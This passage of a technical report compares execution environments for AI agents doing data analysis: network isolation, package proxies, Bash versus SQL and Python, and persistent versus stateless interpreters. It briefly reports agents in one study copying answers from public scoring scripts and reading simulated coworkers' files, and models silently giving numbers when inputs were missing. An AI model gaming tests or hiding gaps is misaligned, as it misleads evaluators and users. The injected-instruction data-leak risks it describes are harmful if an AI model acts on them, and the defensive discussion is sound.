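Chen and Evans are still customers, so nobody knows yet how long they will stay. The Kaplan–Meier method counts them as customers for the months observed so far, without treating them as having left. The model's code imports lifelines, a Python library that includes the method, but the container does not have it. Python raises a `ModuleNotFoundError` that names the library, and the model runs `pip install lifelines`.

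#### No network

When `pip` can't connect, it retries several times, prints warnings, and then reports that it found no matching distribution. It ends with the same error when a package does not exist, so the model needs the earlier warnings to distinguish the two cases. OpenAI's way of shortening output would probably keep them. But models often shorten output themselves, for example with `pip install lifelines 2>&1 | tail -2`, which would remove the warnings and return exit status 0 even though the installation failed, because `tail` succeeded.

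Other programs' error messages can be just as unclear. A developer's tests in *Responses API Outage* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, show that `curl`, a program for making web requests, returned "Could not resolve host" when the shell tool's network was disabled. A misspelt address normally produces the same message. Telling the model that it has no network access can keep it from wasting steps trying to install software or trying different addresses.

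The model could ask the user to upload the library and its dependencies, as Willison did in 2023, or it could write the calculation itself. One of the five customers leaves after two months, so four-fifths remain. One of the other four leaves after four months, so the share falls to 4/5 × 3/4, or three-fifths. Chen has been observed for only six months, so only Diaz and Evans are still in the calculation at eight months. Diaz leaves then, and the share falls to 3/5 × 1/2, or three-tenths. The median stay is eight months, when the share first falls below half.

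A simpler script might use only the three customers who have left and report a median of four months, half the correct figure, without raising an error. Blocking the network can therefore lead to a silent error if the model replaces a tested library with an unsuitable shortcut.

The code cannot send the customer file to an outside server if the network block works as intended. As with Anthropic's container, private data could still leak through the model's answer or another tool.

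#### A package proxy

With a package proxy, `pip` installs lifelines, and the model can run the analysis and get a result of eight months. Its code still cannot download the library's documentation or fetch other data. If the proxy does not offer a package, the model has the same choices as before.

In normal use, the proxy receives the names and versions of the packages that the code requests, but no customer data. However, code could put private text into those requests, and the proxy might forward it or store it where someone else can read it. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) reports that Check Point researchers found a way for ChatGPT containers belonging to different accounts to exchange data through an internal package service, which OpenAI has since shut down. It is unclear whether this is why package installation stopped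 working in Chat.

A package can also contain malicious code, which would run with access to customers.csv. The proxy makes it harder for this code to send the file elsewhere, but the code could still change the file or the result.

#### Open internet

With open internet access, the model sees the same message when an installation succeeds. If something goes wrong, it can also read the library's documentation, get the source code from GitHub, or look up the error message. If an analysis needs current exchange rates, the model can fetch them without the user's help.

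However, malicious code or an injected instruction could leak everything the model's code can read, including the whole customer file and any passwords stored in the container. In ChatGPT Work, that could include files from earlier tasks. The leak need not cause an error or change the answer, so the user might see a correct median of eight months and have no reason to suspect anything.

A network allowlist reduces this risk while still letting the model install the library. OpenRouter, which offers its own version of OpenAI's shell tool, notes that for `pip` to work, the allowlist must include both PyPI and the separate host that stores the package files. If either is missing, the model gets a connection error, and the developer has to add the missing host.

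Since code can still send stolen data to an allowed address, OpenAI advises developers to allow only domains that attackers cannot use to receive it. That advice is hard to follow for sites where anyone can open an account and upload files, such as GitHub, which OpenAI's own example allows.

The Agents API also lets developers specify packages in advance, and OpenAI installs them before the agent starts. A developer could include lifelines, pin its version and add a command that checks whether it loads. If the check fails, the agent does not start. This avoids an installation attempt during the analysis, but the developer has to know which libraries the work will need.

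## The Braintrust and Vercel test: Bash, SQL and file tools on the same questions

Anthropic and OpenAI both added a shell to products that had offered only Python. Some developers go further and argue that an agent needs little more than a shell and a file system. They reason that models have seen so much code and so many terminal sessions in training that they can find what they need with standard commands, and that purpose-built tools mostly hinder them. In January 2026, Braintrust, a company that makes software for evaluating AI applications, tested this claim on structured data, where a database is the obvious alternative to a folder of files.

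### Vercel's five queries

Vercel, a web-hosting company that also makes tools for building agents, had argued for the idea a month earlier. Its internal agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries in SQL. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* explains that the company first gave d0 specialised tools for finding tables, planning queries and checking syntax. It then deleted most of them and let the model run Bash commands, asking whether Bash was all the agent needed.

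The new version answered all five test queries, one more than the old version. Average time fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds, and average token use fell from about 102,000 to 61,000. Both versions used Claude Opus 4.5, so a better model does not explain the difference.

Five queries make a very small test, though. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would answer all five correctly about one time in three. The averages also depend heavily on one query, which the old version failed after 724 seconds and 100 steps and the new version solved in 141 seconds. If the average times cover all five queries, that failure took up more than half of the old version's total time.

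Vercel also kept SQL. Its published code lists two tools for the agent, down from 17, although Vercel describes Bash as the only one. One tool runs shell commands and the other runs SQL. The model uses the shell to read files that explain what each business measure means, how to calculate it, and how the tables fit together. It then writes a query and runs it with the SQL tool. Vercel says d0 queries the company's data warehouse through a read-only schema, which should stop a bad query from changing the data whichever tools the model has. A template Vercel published for data-analysis agents also pairs a shell for exploration with a separate SQL tool.

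The five queries are therefore weak evidence that a shell is good for reading documentation, and they provide no evidence that it can replace a database. Vercel adds that the change worked only because its documentation was already good, and that a team with undocumented tables would just get "faster bad queries".

### Three agents

*Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) describes Braintrust's test, which used GitHub issues and pull requests. An issue is a bug report or a request, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. An easy question was how many open issues mentioned "security". A harder one required finding bug reports that someone later claimed to have fixed in a pull request.

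The SQL agent queried the data in a SQLite database. The Bash agent had the same data as JSON files, a text format in which each value has a named field, and could run shell commands on them. The third agent could only search and read files. The first run gave these results:

| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Bash | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
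| Search and read | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

SQL did best on every measure. Surprisingly, the Bash agent was less accurate than the agent with only search and read tools. Goyal found that the Bash agent wrote unusually sophisticated commands, chaining programs such as `find`, `grep`, `jq` and `awk`, but these did not lead to better answers. The search-and-read agent used more tokens but finished in less than a third of the time, which suggests that the Bash agent spent much of its 401 seconds waiting for commands to finish.

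### Faults in the emulator and the test

The Bash agent's commands ran in just-bash, Vercel's emulator of Bash and many common commands. Commands that should have taken milliseconds hit a ten-second limit. Goyal traced the problem to `stat` calls, which look up details such as a file's size and type, across 68,000 files. With that many files, a delay of 0.15 milliseconds per file uses up the ten seconds. The fault was in the emulator, and its developers then made it faster.

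The test was flawed because the Bash agent's prompt did not describe how the JSON files were structured. A model can query a SQLite database for its table and column names, but to learn the fields of a JSON file it has to open some examples. Suppose the files record whether an issue is open in a field called `state`, but the model guesses `status`. A filter in `jq`, a program for processing JSON, then matches nothing and gives a count of 0 without an error message. The same guess in SQL would normally produce the error "no such column". Braintrust added a description of the structure and some example commands to the prompt, which helped but did not close the gap.

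Some of the reference answers were also wrong. After checking failed cases by hand, the testers corrected five questions. One asked which repositories had the most unique issue reporters, but it was unclear whether to count by repository or by the organisation that owned it. Other questions had reference answers that did not match the dataset, and the Bash agent sometimes lost marks for finding valid results that the reference answer had missed. The testers also found a data-loading bug that caused off-by-one errors.

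These corrections also cast some doubt on SQL's perfect score. To get full marks against a wrong reference answer, an agent has to make the same mistake. That could easily happen if someone had produced the reference answers with similar queries on the same database, but Goyal does not explain where they came from. He does say that the SQL agent occasionally made mistakes in later runs.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the shell and from keeping the data in separate files. A single SQL query can match bug reports with later pull requests and return only the matching rows. In a shell, the agent has to extract issue numbers from one set of files, search for them in the other, and compare the dates. Each step can drop records without raising an error, and any intermediate output adds tokens to the history.

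Goyal reports that the gap narrowed considerably after the repairs, so the 52.7 percent figure is a poor estimate of what a model can do with a working shell.

### just-bash as a sandbox

An ordinary shell can start Python, but the one in this test probably could not. Early documentation in Incanta's copy of *just-bash* describes compiled programs as "inherently unsupported". Commands such as `grep` are built into the emulator, so it doesn't need to start other programs, and the emulator itself is part of the security boundary.

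The documentation for a later version, *just-bash*, lists Python and JavaScript as options that are off by default because they give an attacker more to exploit. Network access is also off by default, and the `curl` command does not exist until a developer configures network access. A model that tries `curl` before then gets "command not found", which is less misleading than the "Could not resolve host" that OpenAI's shell tool returned when its network was disabled.

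Developers can also let the emulator read a real folder while keeping every change in memory. If an agent then overwrote sales.csv, the original file would still contain the pending sale.

The emulator runs inside the application that uses it, without a virtual machine to isolate it, so a flaw in the emulator could expose the application's files and memory. Vercel calls the software a beta and recommends its separate virtual-machine product for running arbitrary programs.

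### Checking SQL against the files

Braintrust also tried an agent with both Bash and the SQLite database. It often ran a SQL query and then searched the files with `grep` to check the answer. Goyal attributes the agent's consistent 100 percent accuracy to this checking. The agent used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone, which would be roughly 310,000 per question, less than a third of what the Bash agent used in the first run.

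The check works because there are two copies of the data, so a search of the files can reveal a record that the loading program skipped or rows that a query left out. But the same model writes both the query and the search. If it misunderstands the question, or if the original GitHub data is wrong, both methods can give the same wrong answer.

Other agents also combine SQL and the shell when they can. In *Octopus* (2026), an agent with a shell, SQL and tools for finding tables used SQL on 71.5 percent of 951 questions and the shell on 54.3 percent, so it must have used both on at least a quarter of them.

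Braintrust's test covers only one dataset, and Goyal gives neither the number of questions nor the name of the model. Both companies have products in the field. Vercel makes the just-bash emulator and published the article on its own site, and Goyal notes there that the test software integrates with just-bash. There is little reason to suspect bias in favour of just-bash, since its first results were bad. Goyal's main lesson, that detailed records of each run matter more than which tool wins, suits Braintrust, which sells evaluation software.

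The test also had no Python agent, so it is unknown whether one would have performed more like the SQL agent or the Bash agent. Python could have loaded all 68,000 files once and kept them in memory for later steps, and it includes a module for SQLite.

### What a general computer adds

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models perform when they can use a computer and when they answer directly. LLM-in-Sandbox, the method it introduced, gives a model a container with a Bash tool, a file editor and a tool for ending the task. The container has internet access, Python and a few scientific libraries, and the model can install anything else it needs. The researchers tested seven models on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and following detailed instructions.

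Six of the seven models did better with the computer in 32 of their 36 comparisons. Qwen3-Coder had the largest gain, from 26.0 to 41.5 percent in mathematics. GPT-5 rose from 87.8 to 97.9 percent in mathematics but fell from 55.8 to 49.0 percent in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 points on following instructions. The seventh and smallest model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 46.0 to 32.5 percent in mathematics. It took almost twice as many turns as the others on average but rarely used the computer productively.

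In one task, a model had to write three sentences of equal length with no words in common. It wrote a Python script to count the characters and search for combinations that fit. For a chemistry question, a model installed Java and a program that converts compound names into molecular structures. With long reports, a model used `grep` and `sed` to find relevant passages, then wrote a Python script to extract the information.

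On long documents, too, the measured benefit of files depends on the baseline. When models had the computer, moving the documents from the prompt into files raised the average score from 35.6 to 49.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 11.9 to 61.8. But Claude scored 60.5 without the computer and with the documents in its prompt, so the files mostly reversed a drop that appeared when it had both the tools and a very long prompt. The reduction in tokens was more convincing. Qwen3-Coder's use on these tasks fell from about 103,000 to 13,000 per question, although having a computer increased token use on most other tasks.

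The study is good evidence that capable models benefit from being able to run code, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the shell and how much from Python. The shell made it easy to install software and search files, while Python did much of the calculation. The six areas it covered also did not include table analysis.

### SQL against Python on messy tables

SQL's clear win in Braintrust's test depended on someone having already put the data into a suitable database. Hu, Tok and colleagues (2026), in *BI-Agent and BI-Bench*, used less tidy data. They took 100 questions from real business dashboards and gave models the underlying tables, which the models had to find, reshape and combine. Each model answered every question ten times in SQL and ten times in Python, with and without specialised tools for those steps. The table gives the accuracy of five of the ten models:

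| Model | SQL | SQL with tools | Python | Python with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 60.2% | 59.5% | 65.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.0% | 36.7% | 55.6% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.5% | 30.8% | 53.2% | 57.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 36.2% | 44.8% | 35.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.3% | 45.3% | 3.1% | 27.3% |

Without the tools, eight of the ten models were more accurate in Python, though some only slightly. One likely reason is the shape of the tables. In one example, each store has a row and each month from January 2007 to December 2009 has its own column. To add up sales by date or match them with a budget, the model first has to turn the months into values in a single column. Pandas has a function for this, but SQLite doesn't, so the model has to write a separate selection for each of the 36 months and combine the results, which gives it many chances to make mistakes.

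*Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 145 questions about government data, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.545 with Python and 0.241 with SQL, and GPT-4o scored 0.303 and 0.145. Syntax errors and wrong columns were more common in the SQL queries.

The specialised tools in Hu and colleagues' test helped every model, by an average of 14 points in SQL and 11 in Python. This is compatible with Vercel's experience because the tools did different jobs. Many of Vercel's tools summarised documentation that the model could read directly, whereas Hu and colleagues' tools ran algorithms for reshaping and joining tables, which models often got wrong. The specialised tools also roughly doubled GPT-5.5's cost per question. GPT-OSS-120B improved the most because, without the tools, it usually answered after two or three calls and barely looked at the data.

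### Bash against Python

No 2026 study seems to have compared Python and Bash directly on data analysis. The best support for the claim about Bash comes from office work. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. The models worked with Bash, with a catalogue of narrow tools, or with Python programs that could only call those tools.

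In the simulated company, Opus scored 69.4 percent with Bash, 52.9 with restricted Python and 44.9 when it called the tools directly. On the professional tasks, its scores were 48.5, 40.1 and 41.1 respectively. GPT-5.5 also did best with Bash on both sets. Adding the catalogue to Bash did not detectably improve results overall. Bash used 19 to 72 percent fewer tokens than direct tool calls.

These results do not show that Bash is a better language than Python. The restricted programs could reach only the catalogue, while the Bash agents could run any program in their environment, including Python. On the professional tasks, a typical shell call contained 12 lines, and agents often used the shell mainly to start a longer program in another language.

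The wider access also made cheating easier. During development, agents with a shell took answers from the test's public scoring scripts or read the files of simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. Mak and colleagues stopped this by blocking the website that held the scripts and encrypting the coworkers' information, and the agents kept the shell. They recommend Bash for organisations that can isolate the code, and restricted programs for those whose rules require a fixed set of actions.

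Just encouraging an agent to use the command line may not help much. *DSAgentBench* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o worked on data-science tasks from screenshots, telling it to prefer the terminal raised its success rate only from 19.34 to 20.73 percent.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compares Bash and Python more closely, on bug fixing. Three models attempted each of 65 problems ten times, using either Bash or unrestricted Python. Success rates were similar, but the models needed fewer steps with Python: 46 instead of 77 for Qwen3-Coder, 47 instead of 65 for Kimi K2.5, and 55 instead of 80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also inspected 100 of the Python actions, and the Bash agents could have done 97 of them too.

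The models took fewer steps with Python because they did more in each one, for example by searching several files, changing them and running a check in a single block of code. They therefore also processed fewer tokens. But their results were slightly less consistent with Python. The estimated chance that five attempts at the same problem would all succeed fell from 29.0 to 26.5 percent for Kimi and from 4.6 to 1.6 percent for Qwen3-Coder. Python's stricter handling of data had little chance to affect the results, because fixing bugs rarely depends on how a program treats a bad cell in a table.

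## An experiment on Python variables that persist or reset between steps

Python lets an agent do more in each step, and a persistent interpreter, such as the one in Anthropic's tool, can also save work between steps because a table loaded in one step is still in memory for the next. A stateless interpreter clears its variables after each step, so the agent has to print what it will need later, save it somewhere else or compute it again.

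In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had learned to work under one of these rules and then had to work under the other. They call the rule a runtime contract, and they call the interpreter a persistent or stateless runtime, depending on which rule it follows. With a limit of 25 tool calls per step, an agent that had learned to rely on its variables scored 0.66 when they persisted and 0.07 when they did not. With a limit of 80 calls, the same change lowered its score much less.

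### The Opaque Knapsack task

In the main task, Opaque Knapsack, the agent tries to maximize the total value of the items it puts in a bag with a weight limit. There are 40 to 65 items, each with a weight, a value and a class, which is a letter. The agent sees none of these properties at the start. The bag accepts only four of the classes.

The agent writes Python code that can call four functions. `list_items()` returns the items' identifiers, `inspect()` returns the weight, value and class of one item, `take_item()` puts an item in the bag, and `finish()` ends the task. No function lists the permitted classes, so the agent has to find them by trying to take items. Trying to take an item from a forbidden class raises an error and does no harm, but an item from a permitted class goes into the bag permanently, so testing a class with a poor item wastes some of the weight limit.

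The score is the value of the bag divided by the highest value possible, which makes 1 a perfect result. To get a good score, the agent has to inspect most of the items, keep a table of what it finds and then choose from the table. The first part might look like this:

```python
import json
items = json.loads(list_items())
records = {}
for item in items:
    records[item] = json.loads(inspect(item))
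```

The variables `items` and `records` are still available in the next step if the runtime is persistent, but not if it is stateless. The bag keeps its contents even in a stateless runtime. The model cannot find the lost records in its history either, because a function's result appears there only if the code prints it.

The agent can still solve the task without persistent variables. It can print each record and copy the useful ones into its later code, or inspect an item again and get the same answer. The inspection budget counts only distinct items, so repeat inspections do not use it up, but they do count towards the limit on tool calls per step.

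### Two agents and two runtimes

The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with eight billion parameters. May and colleagues produced training examples by having a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, attempt each problem once in a persistent runtime and once in a stateless one. Both attempts passed the quality checks for 1,109 of the 1,900 problems, and the researchers used 1,000 of these. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the traces (records of complete runs) from the persistent runtime and another on those from the stateless runtime.

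Because the traces came in pairs, both agents learned from the same problems, but the solutions handled intermediate results differently. In the persistent traces, Gemini kept tables in variables and reused them later. In the stateless traces, it printed and rebuilt them, which made the average trace 10,700 tokens long, compared with 4,600 for the persistent traces.

May and colleagues tested each agent in both runtimes on 25 new problems, with up to 40 steps per problem. They limited tool calls to either 25 or 80 per step. Listing and inspecting 60 items takes 61 calls, so the job fits in one step with a limit of 80 but needs at least three with a limit of 25. When code reaches the limit, the runtime stops it before the next call and returns an error, along with anything the code has already printed.

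The agents were told which runtime they were in. The prompt for the persistent runtime included the rule "globals persist; never repaste code", and the stateless prompt had the opposite rule. Each prompt also gave matching examples, and every result listed the variables currently available.

### The scores

The table gives the average score for each combination:

| Training | Runtime in the test | 25 calls per step | 80 calls per step |
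|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The runtime gap is how much the persistent-trained agent's score drops when its variables stop persisting. It is 0.66 − 0.07 = 0.59 with 25 calls and 0.77 − 0.61 = 0.16 with 80 calls, calculated from the rounded figures.

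A gap like this could appear simply because the persistent runtime is easier for any agent. To allow for that, May and colleagues calculate an interaction, D, which subtracts the corresponding difference for the stateless-trained agent. If Q is the average score, and its two letters give the training runtime and then the test runtime (P for persistent, S for stateless), the formula is:

D = (Q_PP − Q_PS) − (Q_SP − Q_SS)

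D would be zero if the persistent runtime helped both agents equally. With 25 calls, D is (0.66 − 0.07) − (0.12 − 0.26) = 0.73. With 80 calls, it is (0.77 − 0.61) − (0.23 − 0.51) = 0.44. The moderation, T, measures how much the lower call limit strengthens the interaction, and is the difference between the two values of D, 0.73 − 0.44 = 0.29. The unrounded scores give a D of 0.43 with 80 calls and a T of 0.31. The 95 percent interval for T runs from 0.04 to 0.57, so T is fairly certain to be positive, but its size is uncertain.

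D should be interpreted carefully because it combines two effects. With 80 calls, 0.28 of the 0.44 comes from the stateless-trained agent, which did worse when its variables persisted. Missing variables cannot explain that drop, since none were lost. The unfamiliar prompt may have confused the agent, or it may have learned a routine that fitted only one set of instructions. The runtime gap with 25 calls is better evidence of the harm that losing variables can do.

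The stateless-trained agent also scored poorly in its own runtime, probably partly because printed records fill the context window. With 25 calls per step, 260 of its model calls over the 25 problems failed because the history was too long, compared with 85 for the persistent-trained agent in the persistent runtime.

With 80 calls allowed, the persistent-trained agent used about 162,000 tokens per problem in the stateless runtime, 4.4 times as many as in the persistent one, because it kept rebuilding its table. The loss in score at this limit was modest, so reporting only those scores would have left out both the extra token use and the collapse at the lower limit.

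### How the agent lost its place

Suppose there are 60 items, the limit is 25 calls and the agent runs the code above. Listing the items uses one call and inspecting the first 24 uses the rest. The runtime then stops the loop.

In the persistent runtime, `records` still holds 24 entries and `items` the full list, so the agent can continue with the 25th item and finish the inspections in two more steps. In the tests, the agent trained with persistent variables never went back to the listing after such a cut-off when its variables persisted.

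In the stateless runtime, both variables are gone. If the agent's next piece of code refers to `items`, Python raises a `NameError`, the exception for a name that has no value. The agent then lists the items again and starts inspecting from the first one. It gets the same 24 records, reaches the limit at the same place and loses them again. It started over this way after 84 percent of its cut-offs.

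On average, the agent made 681 inspections per problem but reached 25.7 different items, so 96 percent of the inspections were repeats. It had seen nearly all of those items by the end of the first step. It used up all its steps in 23 of the 25 problems. The same agent in the persistent runtime needed only 89 inspections to reach 36.8 different items.

The agent inspected only a few items, but they would have been enough for a decent score. May and colleagues replayed the runs and calculated that the best bag it could have filled from those items was worth 0.71 of the optimum on average. The agent achieved about 9 percent of that value because its repeated inspections used up the calls in each step and left none for taking items. Giving it four times as many steps and a longer time limit didn't help, and it scored 0.09.

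### Why the error message did not lead to a recovery

A `NameError` names the missing variable, and the traceback shows the line that needed it. The agent made the usual repair by defining the variable, but this took more tool calls than one step allowed, so the agent was cut off again.

The agent could instead have inspected 20 items, printed their records and moved on to the next 20 in the following step. The prompt gave the call limit and the reset rule, which was enough information to work this out. But in the agent's training examples, a table built in one step was still available in the next, and the agent kept following that routine after it no longer worked.

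May and colleagues tested whether the missing variables were the whole problem by changing the stateless runtime so that variables survived a cut-off, for one step only, without telling the agent. The `NameError`s after cut-offs disappeared, but the score rose only from 0.04 to 0.13, while the fully persistent runtime scored 0.58 in the same batch of tests. The agent still started over after 76 percent of the cut-offs, overwriting a table that was now available.

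In another version, the runtime also gave the agent a list of the variables that had survived. The agent then started over after 31 percent of the cut-offs instead of 86 percent, but its score stayed at 0.08. This result is harder to interpret because the rest of the prompt still described a runtime that resets and gave examples of rebuilding. An agent with consistent instructions, or with training on interrupted work, might have made better use of the variables. Still, keeping the data isn't enough if the agent has no routine for resuming.

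### Missing inputs that cause no error

A `NameError` at least stops the code before it can produce a wrong answer. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a case without that protection, in which earlier results disappear from the text the model reads. In one task, the model added a new number to two of its earlier answers at each step and kept the last four digits. The harness showed the model only its most recent answers.

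In one run with four answers visible, step 7 needed the answers from steps 1 and 5, but the answer from step 1 was no longer visible. GPT-5.6 answered 3090 without comment, when the correct answer was 6392. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the answers it still had, which did not include the one from step 1, and also gave 3090. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the answer from step 1 was unavailable but continued anyway. The models could not look up the missing answer in this test, so they could not have solved the step, but they could have reported that instead of giving a number.

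A separate recall task shows that the missing information caused the errors. When Mehrotra and colleagues put the missing value back into the prompt, accuracy on the affected steps rose from 11.3 percent to 100 percent. When they instead added an irrelevant value of the same length, accuracy fell to zero.

The errors also spread. In one 64-step run of the addition task, 19 answers were wrong because an input was missing. In another 26, the model had all its inputs and added them correctly, but some of the inputs were its own earlier wrong answers, so checking the arithmetic in those steps alone would not reveal the error.

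If the model had done the sums in Python and kept its answers in variables, erasing a variable would have raised an exception at step 7. In this respect, losing variables is safer than losing text from the history, unless the model responds to the exception by typing in a guess.

Stronger models also seem less likely to get stuck in a loop like the one in the knapsack task. In 88 trials, Mehrotra and colleagues asked models to reconstruct a missing result by reading earlier ones. The models succeeded in 69 trials, always with the fewest possible reads, and failed in the other 19 because they stopped too early. These trials were easier in one way, because the models only had to choose what to read and the harness did the arithmetic.

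### How far the knapsack result applies

The drop from 0.66 to 0.07 comes from a small model trained narrowly on an artificial puzzle, so it is not a forecast for a large general-purpose model. May and colleagues did find a similar effect when they repeated the training with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Lowering the call limit widened the runtime gap by 0.51 and 0.40, respectively, compared with 0.44 in the main test with Qwen3-8B.

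The agents also explored a network with traps, keys and a locked gate and, in a separate puzzle, worked out a hidden numerical rule. They usually wrote shorter steps on these two puzzles, so they rarely or never reached the call limit, and lowering it had no detectable effect on the score gap between runtimes. The persistent-trained agent still scored lower in the stateless runtime on both. On the hidden rule, with 25 calls per step, its score fell from 0.70 to 0.33 even though no step was cut off. A reset can therefore lower an agent's score without interrupting a step, but the near-total failure appeared only when the limit cut a long step in two.

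The prompts are a more serious problem because May and colleagues changed the instructions and examples describing the runtime whenever they changed the runtime itself. A comparison between runtimes therefore measures the combined effect of both changes, not just the loss of variables. The two agents' training also differed in more than persistence, because the stateless traces were more than twice as long and some exceeded the length limit and lost material. The comparison between 25 and 80 calls is cleaner because only the limit changed, while the model, the runtime and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

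Loops can be interrupted in similar ways during data analysis. An agent might hit a time limit after downloading 24 of 60 monthly reports in one step, or while fitting a slow model to each region in turn. If its variables then disappear, it must likewise either start over or find a way to continue.

### Files as a substitute for variables

Each Python script that an agent runs from a shell is normally a new process, so it starts without variables from earlier scripts but can still read saved files. *Quine* (2026) describes agents built as ordinary operating-system processes and treats the file system as their long-term memory.

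May and colleagues did not test a shell, so what follows is an inference. An agent with a shell could add each record to a file as soon as it had inspected the item. After a cut-off, the next script could read the file and continue with the items it did not contain, so the agent would lose at most the record it was working on. It should do far better than 0.07 with 25 calls per step, even though none of its variables survive.

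Files allow recovery only if the agent writes them before the interruption. The agent trained with persistent variables had no reason to learn to do this. In a shell, it would probably have built its table in memory, lost it and hit the same `NameError`. The test in which variables survived also suggests that an agent can ignore saved data and start over.

Saving to files helps even in a persistent interpreter, because variables disappear if the process crashes or the container expires. An agent that writes important results to disk can recover from these failures if the files survive.

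### Keeping work done before an exception

*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system for interactive programmatic tool calling, in which code in a persistent interpreter can call other tools. The interpreter runs code one statement at a time and keeps the results of earlier statements if a later one raises an exception.

Suppose a step fetches a year of bank transactions, groups them by shop and then fails because the last line contains a misspelt column name. In I-PTC, the agent can correct that line and run only that, whereas in a stateless interpreter it has to fetch and group the transactions again. A Python notebook, a document in which a person runs code in separate cells, also keeps work done before an exception.

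Mao and colleagues compared I-PTC with stateless code on 240 tasks that used simulated calendars, shops, maps and payment services. With I-PTC, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 71.5 to 80.0 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at about 83 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 83.9 to 80.6 percent. I-PTC also lets the model look up tool descriptions when it needs them and adds notes about past errors to those descriptions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of persistent variables.

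A further test on two smaller models isolates the effect of persistence. Persistence raised the average success rate in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 5.7 points, and several of the gains were small enough to be chance. Persistence alone did not save tokens. GPT-5.4 mini used about 129,000 tokens per task with only persistent variables and 72,000 with stateless code. Most of I-PTC's token savings came from looking up tool descriptions on demand.

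Persistence made a clearer difference when a task had a follow-up question. Stateless agents made 27 to 31 tool calls to answer it, while I-PTC agents made 4 to 8 because they still had the data from the first question. GPT-5.4 often reused variables from earlier steps. When Mao and colleagues reran each piece of its code in a fresh interpreter, 61 percent failed because a variable, import or function defined earlier was missing.

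These gains are much smaller than the runtime gap in the knapsack test, probably because Mao and colleagues used general-purpose models that had not recently learned to depend on one runtime. A capable model that knows its variables will disappear can write a longer program or fetch the data again, though this takes extra work. The greater danger is an agent that expects its variables to persist when they do not. Anyone who trains a model on runs from one execution environment should therefore test it in the environment where it will be used.

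### Hidden state

The usual objection to notebooks is hidden state, meaning variables whose values no longer match the code on the page. A person can run cells in any order, edit a cell without rerunning it, or delete a cell while its variables stay in memory. The notebook may then show a result that its visible code would not produce.

Mao and colleagues reply that this is less of a problem for agents because an agent's history is linear. The history lists each piece of code in the order it ran, with its output and any errors. The agent cannot delete a cell, and any cell it reruns appears in the history again. The agent can therefore work out, at least in principle, how every variable got its current value.

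That answers the objection about order and deleted cells, but a variable can go out of date even when everything runs in order. Take sales.csv again, with its three valid amounts and one pending sale:

```python
# Step 1
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
sales["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(sales["amount"], errors="coerce")
n = len(sales)

# Step 2
sales = sales.dropna(subset=["amount"])

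# Step 3
print(sales["amount"].sum() / n)
```

Step 2 removes the pending sale, but `n` is still 4. Step 3 prints 125, the same wrong average that awk produced, and Python raises no error. In a stateless runtime, step 3 would have failed with a `NameError`, and the agent would have had to load and clean the data again. It might have repeated the mistake in the new script, but the count and the deletion would have been a few lines apart and so easier to compare.

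Keeping the changes a step made before an exception carries a similar risk. If a step adds 20 percent tax to every amount and then fails on a later line, the amounts already include the tax. An agent that corrects the later line and reruns the whole step will add the tax twice. The traceback shows where the code stopped, so an agent can avoid this if it accounts for the lines that already took effect.

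The linear history also has to remain complete. After a hundred steps, the harness may have shortened or summarised the code that created a variable, while the variable is still in memory. Mao and colleagues list the risk of stale variables as a limitation of their system. Their follow-up tasks had only two turns, and they note that longer sessions could make such errors more common. They suggest tracking which variables depend on which others and resetting only the outdated ones.

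Some variables were never in the agent's history. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan et al., 2026) describes a persistent Python environment that several agents can share. In its example of a simulated town, one agent changes a weather variable and the others see the new value at once, but the code that changed it is only in the first agent's history. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes other kinds of leftovers, such as a tool that stays registered under its name after a session ends, or saved state that loads into the next session.

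Rerunning the agent's code from the beginning in a fresh interpreter would expose many of these outside influences, because a variable from another agent or session would be undefined. It would not catch the mistake with `n`, since the same steps in the same order would print 125 again. To catch that mistake, it would probably help more to have the agent rewrite the final calculation as one self-contained script and compare the two answers.

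## Restricted Python: smolagents, CaMeL and Python in the browser

The agents in the knapsack experiment acted only by writing Python. In the older and still common approach, the model names a tool and its arguments, usually in JSON, and the harness makes the call. When the agent writes code instead, the developer has to run whatever it writes.

One response is to restrict Python itself. The smolagents interpreter blocks certain operations, and CaMeL's interpreter tracks where each value came from. Pyodide runs ordinary Python inside a web browser, where it has no other programs to start.

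### The case for Python actions

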